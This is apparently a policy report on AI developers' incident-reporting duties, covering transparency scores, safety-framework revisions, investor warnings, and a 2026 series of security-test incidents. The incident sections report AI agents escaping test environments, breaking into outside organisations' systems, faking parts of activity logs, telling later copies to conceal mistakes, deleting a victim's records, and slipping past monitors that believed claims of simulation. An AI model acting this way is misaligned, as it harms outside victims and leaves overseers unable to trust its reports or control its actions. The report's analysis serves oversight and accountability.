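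How many developers would avoid a reporting duty depends on what they would have to disclose. European firms shrank to avoid publishing an income statement online, where rivals could read it, but hardly reacted to lesser duties. Incident reports to American states are confidential, so they should give developers less reason to stay below the computing threshold than a public safety framework or risk assessment would. Only large developers have to publish frameworks and assessments, so a small developer may have little to gain by staying below the threshold.

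Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has already cut a training run to stay below the threshold. Bernard and colleagues had half a million observations close to the limits, but only a few companies train models near 10^26 operations, and many of them don't publish how much computing they used. A developer may also train a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, so a few models just below the threshold wouldn't prove avoidance. An internal document showing that a developer chose a model's size because of the threshold would be good evidence.

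Leaving a jurisdiction is easier to observe. The licence for Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, doesn't allow companies based in the European Union to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta had announced a similar restriction in 2024, which it blamed on unpredictable European regulation. That dispute was largely about using people's data for training, so it is only weak evidence that a reporting duty would drive a developer away.

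The easiest way to avoid reporting may be to classify a system as something the rule doesn't cover, as Tesla did. An AI developer makes the initial decision about whether its model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, and whether it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. If Alder decides in good faith that an event falls outside the definition, it has no duty to report it, but if it knows the event qualifies and describes it as something else, it is concealing it. An official could tell the two apart only by reading Alder's logs.

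## Measurements of what AI companies disclose

Outsiders can measure what AI companies publish, even though they can't read the companies' logs. Two research groups have done this on a large scale. One scores how much companies reveal about their models. The other checks whether companies involved in publicly known AI accidents had warned investors about that kind of risk.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

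*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point per indicator for disclosing a particular fact about its flagship model or its practices, such as how much computing power the final training run used or which outsiders tested the model for risks. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

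| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Signed the EU Code of Practice | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Yes | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | No | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Yes | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Yes | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Yes | Company |
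| DeepSeek | 32 | New | No | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | No | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | No | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Yes | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | No | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | One chapter | Researchers |

(The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic and for Meta. The table uses the pair that reproduces the published average.)

Most of the fall occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points, to 49.

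Even that smaller drop reflects changes in the test as well as in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Some became harder to meet. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

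Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to write their own report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. For six of the others, the researchers searched public sources instead. Those six scored 25 on average, against 54 for the companies that wrote their own, partly because a company can include facts in its report that it had not published before.

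Still, part of the decline in disclosure comes from companies reporting less than they used to. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

### Do companies that sign a code disclose more?

The eight companies that signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice averaged 45, and the five that didn't averaged 34. Without IBM, the gap shrinks from 11 points to four.

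The Code can't have caused much of the gap, because companies prepared their reports in May and June 2025 and the Code came out in July. Wan and colleagues also think it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Selection is a more likely explanation. A company that already publishes most of what a code asks for gives up little by signing it, so the signatories would have been more open even without the Code. But selection can't have been very strict, since Mistral and xAI signed despite having some of the lowest scores, and AI21 Labs did not sign despite having one of the highest.

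Comparing changes in scores, a common way to deal with selection, would make the problem worse here. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the seven signatories' scores fell by about two points on average, while the two non-signatories' scores fell by at least 15. A researcher who overlooked the dates could credit the Code with a benefit of more than 12 points, when the difference was mostly due to a large drop in Meta's score.

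Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security. All five scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

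If they are right, a law that forced the lowest scorers to publish more might also crowd in disclosure from the companies in the middle, which would not want to be left at the bottom. But the five companies also have similar products, lawyers and rivals, which could produce similar scores even if none of them looked at the others.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on another developer's model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask how the model was trained and tested. This fits the field studies, where disclosure depended on who was reading. Amazon also counts as a business supplier, but it scored 39.

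The Index also found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. The field studies suggested that a partial law might lead developers it doesn't bind to advertise capabilities and keep quiet about dangers. Companies already disclosed more about capabilities than about risks before California's law took effect, so a researcher who finds the same imbalance among unbound developers in 2027 can't assume that the law caused it.

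Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise in the 2026 edition because Europe requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. That edition had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. If it keeps the 2025 indicators, scores from two years will be reasonably comparable for the first time, but most of the companies covered will be subject to European rules, Californian rules or both.

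### Counting safety frameworks

A simple measure of disclosure is the number of developers that have published a safety framework, which SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR counted twelve in December 2025, just before the law took effect. All twelve were among the 20 companies that had promised a framework under an international pledge launched in Seoul in 2024. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM, the most open company in the Index, had only summarised its existing practices.

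The twelve included Cohere and Magic, which were probably too small for California's law to require them to publish a framework. This shows that some developers publish without a legal duty, but these two did so under a public pledge and before the law, so it isn't evidence of how developers respond to a law that doesn't cover them.

The count also can't measure the law's effect on the developers it binds. The Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were the ones that mirrored industry practice. If nearly every bound developer had a framework in 2025, nearly every one will have one in 2026, whether or not the law has any effect.

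There seems to be no 2026 count of developers that published a framework without being required to. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies up to June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had published none, and the index's reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one.

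Outsiders often can't tell whether the companies that publish are the ones required to report, because only IBM and Writer disclosed their training compute in the 2025 Transparency Index. A company that hasn't published a framework may still have one. Mistral, for example, signed the EU Code, under which companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, so the office may have a framework from Mistral that the public can't see.

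### Changes that companies don't announce

Counting frameworks does not show whether companies have weakened them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) split the frameworks into individual commitments and followed them through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75 per cent were weakened, removed or moved out of the framework.

For eight of the revisions, the company also published its own account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each change, including new commitments.

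| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the topic, but not what changed or how | 134 | 34% |
| Didn't mention it | 118 | 30% |

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, failing to identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

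Anyone can compare the two versions, so this isn't strictly concealment. It is closer to the truthful but complicated reports in the laboratory experiments. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but it doesn't require the developer to list each commitment it altered.

Companies failed to identify 60 per cent of changes across the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67 per cent across the five completed afterwards. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The coding may also be unreliable, because language models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

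### Accidents and warnings to investors

Companies registered with the SEC have long had to warn investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and these can include risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested what this duty leads companies to disclose by comparing 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and a person checked samples.

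For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event.

| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Mentioning a risk in a filing discloses much less than reporting an incident. For example, the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" in a Microsoft filing counted as a warning of the false statements its Bing chatbot later made. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 per cent).

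That figure doesn't measure how often companies conceal incidents, because the databases rely on press coverage. A company that didn't tell investors about these incidents usually wasn't keeping them secret. Incidents that companies did keep secret aren't in the data, for the same reason that undiscovered cyberattacks were missing from the study by Amir and colleagues.

The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as malfunctions, false outputs and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had mentioned the first type of risk but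 not the second.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to whether anyone can make the company pay for the harm. A crash or a faulty product leads to lawsuits and lost sales, which investors care about. When the harm is spread across the public, usually nobody has a claim against the company. The duty therefore doesn't cover some events, even for companies that it clearly binds and that obey it.

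Materiality also differs from California's revenue threshold in that larger companies are less likely to have to disclose an accident of a given cost. If Alder and Birch were both listed companies and each had an accident costing $2 million, Birch would be more likely to have to tell investors, because the accident would cost more than 3 per cent of its annual revenue, compared with 0.05 per cent of Alder's. The real data may show the same effect. Amazon's filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple's before 12 of its 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single accident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

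The study can't show what the SEC's disclosure duty achieves because it doesn't compare companies under the duty with similar companies that are not. OpenAI, for instance, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but it had no filings to compare.

The trend over time cannot replace a comparison either. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, although the SEC had declined to write special disclosure rules for AI. If it had introduced such rules in early 2023, people would probably have credited them with the fall.

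The data contain a modest test of whether companies follow one another. Microsoft began warning about five types of AI risk in August 2018, but by the end of 2022 no more than 5 per cent of companies mentioned any of them. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of companies mentioning any AI harm rose from 13 to 46 per cent in two years. Companies evidently reacted more to ChatGPT than to Microsoft's example.

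### When everybody gives the same warning

More warnings don't necessarily give investors more information. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Li, No and Wang found that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches before the SEC issued guidance in 2011. The link weakened afterward because companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially at risk.

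In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, for example, 20 will suffer a breach, and official guidance leads many more of the other 80 to publish a warning.

| | Before guidance | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that warn and have a breach | 16 | 19 |
| Companies that warn and have no breach | 24 | 72 |
| Silent companies that have a breach | 4 | 1 |
| Silent companies that have no breach | 56 | 8 |
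| Chance of a breach at a company that warns | 40% | 21% |
| Chance of a breach at a silent company | 7% | 11% |

Before the guidance, companies that gave a warning were six times as likely to have a breach as companies that didn't. Afterwards they were only about twice as likely, although more of the companies that had breaches had given a warning.

Companies' warnings about AI may already have this weakness. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned in advance about the right type of risk for 62 per cent of system failures. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, to see how often warnings would match incidents by chance, the figure was still 54 per cent. Much of the apparent foresight therefore came from some companies listing many risks.

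## The AI security incidents disclosed between July and October 2026

Companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. But in the summer of 2026, several leading developers disclosed within weeks of one another that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during security tests. No law required them to tell the public, and Californian officials said that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the best-known case. These disclosures are the best evidence so far of what AI developers say about accidents when disclosure is voluntary.

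### What happened, and who made it public

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose model the agent was using, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, and they had escaped the test environment.

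OpenAI said in that statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, which was less favourable to the company. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission but hadn't understood what it meant. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and connected it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI's public disclosure therefore came about a day after it learned that it was responsible, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

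Anthropic then checked its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that it started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations and Irregular, the start-up that had built the tests, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

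That search missed a fourth case. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found test runs that the search had left out, including a break-in from January. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after searching about 481 million more records and finding nothing else as serious.

Meta and Google later disclosed incidents too, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). Irregular had run the tests in both cases. Google confirmed its three break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

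| Event | When it happened | When it became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 10–12 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face detected and announced it |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic models | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's own search |
| Unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in British government tests | 25–28 July | 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the tests |
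| Break-in by a Meta model | Unclear | 5 August | Meta announced it |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | 4 September | Reuters linked it to OpenAI |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR |
| Three break-ins by a Google model | May | 18 September | Google confirmed them to a newspaper |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
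| OpenAI agents use American government websites in unexpected ways | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI's own review |
| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, try to hack an Education Department website | Unclear | 25 September | Transluce, a research laboratory |

The Australian case took 14 weeks to become public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. It isn't clear when OpenAI discovered the case, so the company may have been unaware of it for some of those weeks.

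In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that their own AI agents had got into the business systems of the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

### Why OpenAI did not have to tell California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these.

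It is less clear whether the fourth category, deception of the developer, applied. KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, thought that the law's exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour covered OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether the models would deceive their developer, and outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI would have had to report this only if the behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before the investigators published. In September his office still defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

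Even if the case had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have depended on what counts as discovery. Counted from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident, but counted from the first sightings in late May, it would have been due in about the middle of June, nearly a month before the break-in. A duty to report near misses could have alerted officials to the problem while there was still time to prevent the attack.

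Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either. The Google, Australian and American government cases don't seem to qualify, since nobody has reported any injury. It is less certain whether Europe's AI Act applies. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the market, but the main one was an internal prototype, and the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. California does require companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked rather than the AI developer.

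So for these events, some of the world's largest AI developers were as free as Dogwood to keep quiet. This limits what the episode can show about partial reporting rules, because as far as the public can see, no developer involved was required to file a report that could have influenced the others. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Reports under the law are confidential, and even legislators may receive them with trade secrets blacked out, as CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect.

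### Did one disclosure lead to the next?

The events in the table with known dates happened between January and late July. None became public before 16 July, and all of them did within about ten weeks of that date. If developers had disclosed each accident soon after it happened, the public would have learned of those from January, April and May in the spring.

This bunching fits the theory that a first disclosure takes away other firms' excuse for silence. Anthropic's behaviour fits it best. The company wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its search, and the victims it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept the break-ins secret for some time. But its case differs in an important way from the theory's models, in which a firm publishes bad news it already has because silence has started to look suspicious. Anthropic didn't have the bad news until it searched,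 having learned from OpenAI's disclosure where to look, and we don't know whether customers would have held silence against it.

The theory also predicts that a developer with a milder accident will speak up to avoid being confused with one that had a severe accident. Anthropic's July post does list ways its cases differed from OpenAI's. For example, its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. Anthropic concluded that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it partly took this back, saying that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and that it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. It also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July post had not mentioned. Anthropic attributed the weakness of its first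 analysis to its wish to disclose quickly.

The disclosures could have clustered for other reasons. Hugging Face spoke first, and it had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, so OpenAI must have known that somebody might eventually trace them. Once Anthropic had told three organisations that its models had broken in, any of the three could have gone public. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all involved the same contractor, Irregular, which said that Meta's case came from the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If Irregular told its other clients about the fault, they would have found their own cases at about the same time, regardless of how anybody judged their silence.

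Outsiders announced five of the ten events in the table, and Google confirmed a sixth after questions from a newspaper. Of the other four, Anthropic found one because it was preparing for an outside investigation, Meta disclosed one after Anthropic had disclosed the same fault, and OpenAI announced its agents' use of government websites on the day Transluce published its own findings. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is the only clear case of one developer's announcement leading to another's. OpenAI also deserves some credit for describing, at the Black Hat security conference, a later compromise of its own infrastructure that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

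Google's delay is hard to explain with this theory. It stayed silent for 59 days after OpenAI's announcement and 50 days after Anthropic's, while people across the industry were discussing escaped AI agents. If silence had become damaging, Google should have spoken sooner, unless it didn't know it had something to disclose.

### Late discovery or late disclosure?

A company that says nothing about an accident for two months may be hiding it or may not have found it. The public record doesn't show which was true of Google, and it doesn't fully settle the question for OpenAI either, although OpenAI gave outsiders access.

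Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. According to METR (2026), they took no payment and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers knew in late May or whether the managers responded properly. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI called this an open question.

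METR has since called for deeper investigations, possibly lasting weeks or months, into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic may have wanted to look more open than OpenAI, or the two sides may have learned from the first attempt.

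There is good reason to think that developers miss a lot. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies ideas from criminology to the incidents of 2026, gives several examples of incomplete monitoring. No monitor was checking the reasoning of OpenAI's agents while they attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI says that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. In another case, an OpenAI model in training wrote instructions telling later copies of itself to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered 20 per cent of the samples caught this six weeks later.

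In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, after the fact. Three of its four incidents happened in one run each, and the other in four runs. A company that reviewed a random tenth of its runs would have a 90 per cent chance of missing a given single-run incident, and a 48 per cent chance (0.9 to the seventh power) of missing all seven affected runs and concluding that nothing had happened.

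Automated readers make mistakes too, so reading everything isn't a complete answer. Anthropic tested new monitors on its old incidents and found that they would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

Hugging Face had a similar problem as the target of the attack. Its security software detected the attack but did not rate it as critical, so it did not alert the staff on call. A setting like this can affect whether an accident becomes public as much as anyone's incentives do.

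### Developers that have said nothing

In late July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no similar incidents, and warned that this didn't mean there hadn't been any. In fact, Google's three break-ins had happened two months earlier, and Meta announced its own case within two weeks.

Ortutay's timeline, which runs to 30 September, contains no case from Mistral, xAI, any Chinese developer or any small developer. These developers may run fewer tests of this kind, isolate them better, or not look at the results, so their absence doesn't show that their models behaved better or that they are hiding something. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million records for a second reading by an AI model. A small company might not be able to afford that, even if it kept the records.

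Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise say that their data can't show how common such behaviour is, because they could include an incident only if somebody had observed it and disclosed it in a source they could read. Of the 16 incidents they list, 13 involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Google and Meta break-ins are missing, probably because the study excluded cases known only from the press. A safety ranking based on this list would put OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom, though they published the most.

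Knowing how many tests each company ran would help in comparing their incident counts, but test conditions and the definition of an incident also matter. In the British government's tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or one in 12. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The British testers had deliberately given agents internet access and also counted lesser actions, such as messages to strangers, while many of Anthropic's agents may have had no way to reach the internet. The British figures are still useful for comparing models under similar conditions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, over 35. An outside tester with access could produce similar figures for a model whose developer discloses nothing.

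### What disclosure cost

OpenAI's first statement led to demands for more. By 24 July, executives at other AI companies wanted to know how the break-in had happened, and OpenAI had promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). The next day Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build better defences, ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

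The technical report then gave critics better evidence. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. He said that continuing to test after the first signs of trouble was reckless. Stanciuc points out that the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own account. The same day Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to the report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

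A developer can be sued over an event that falls outside SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

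The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly.

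Scrutiny also spread to duties that SB 53 does impose on large developers. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, this may have broken SB 53. The accusation concerned new models, not the break-in.

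It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from disclosure and how much from the accident itself. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so investigators might have reached OpenAI anyway, and a company exposed by others could have fared worse. The two companies that the trade commission confirmed it had subpoenaed had published the most about their incidents, but one was responsible for the largest attack and the other had found four break-ins. The study by Amir and colleagues has the same problem, since the cyberattacks that listed companies hid may also have been the worse ones.

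Rivals may not make these distinctions. A developer that has found an old break-in in its logs may notice mainly that the evidence for Hawley's criticism came from OpenAI's own report, and decide not to disclose the break-in.

OpenAI had once opposed California's SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company may have concluded from the attack that the law was too weak. It also had a commercial reason, because a developer whose incident is already public loses little from a wider reporting duty and gains if its competitors have to report theirs.

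### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

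The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public can't check either account without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, particularly about security flaws, but it can also use such rules to hide embarrassing facts. Either way, employees now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but that protection doesn't extend to reports made to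 METR.
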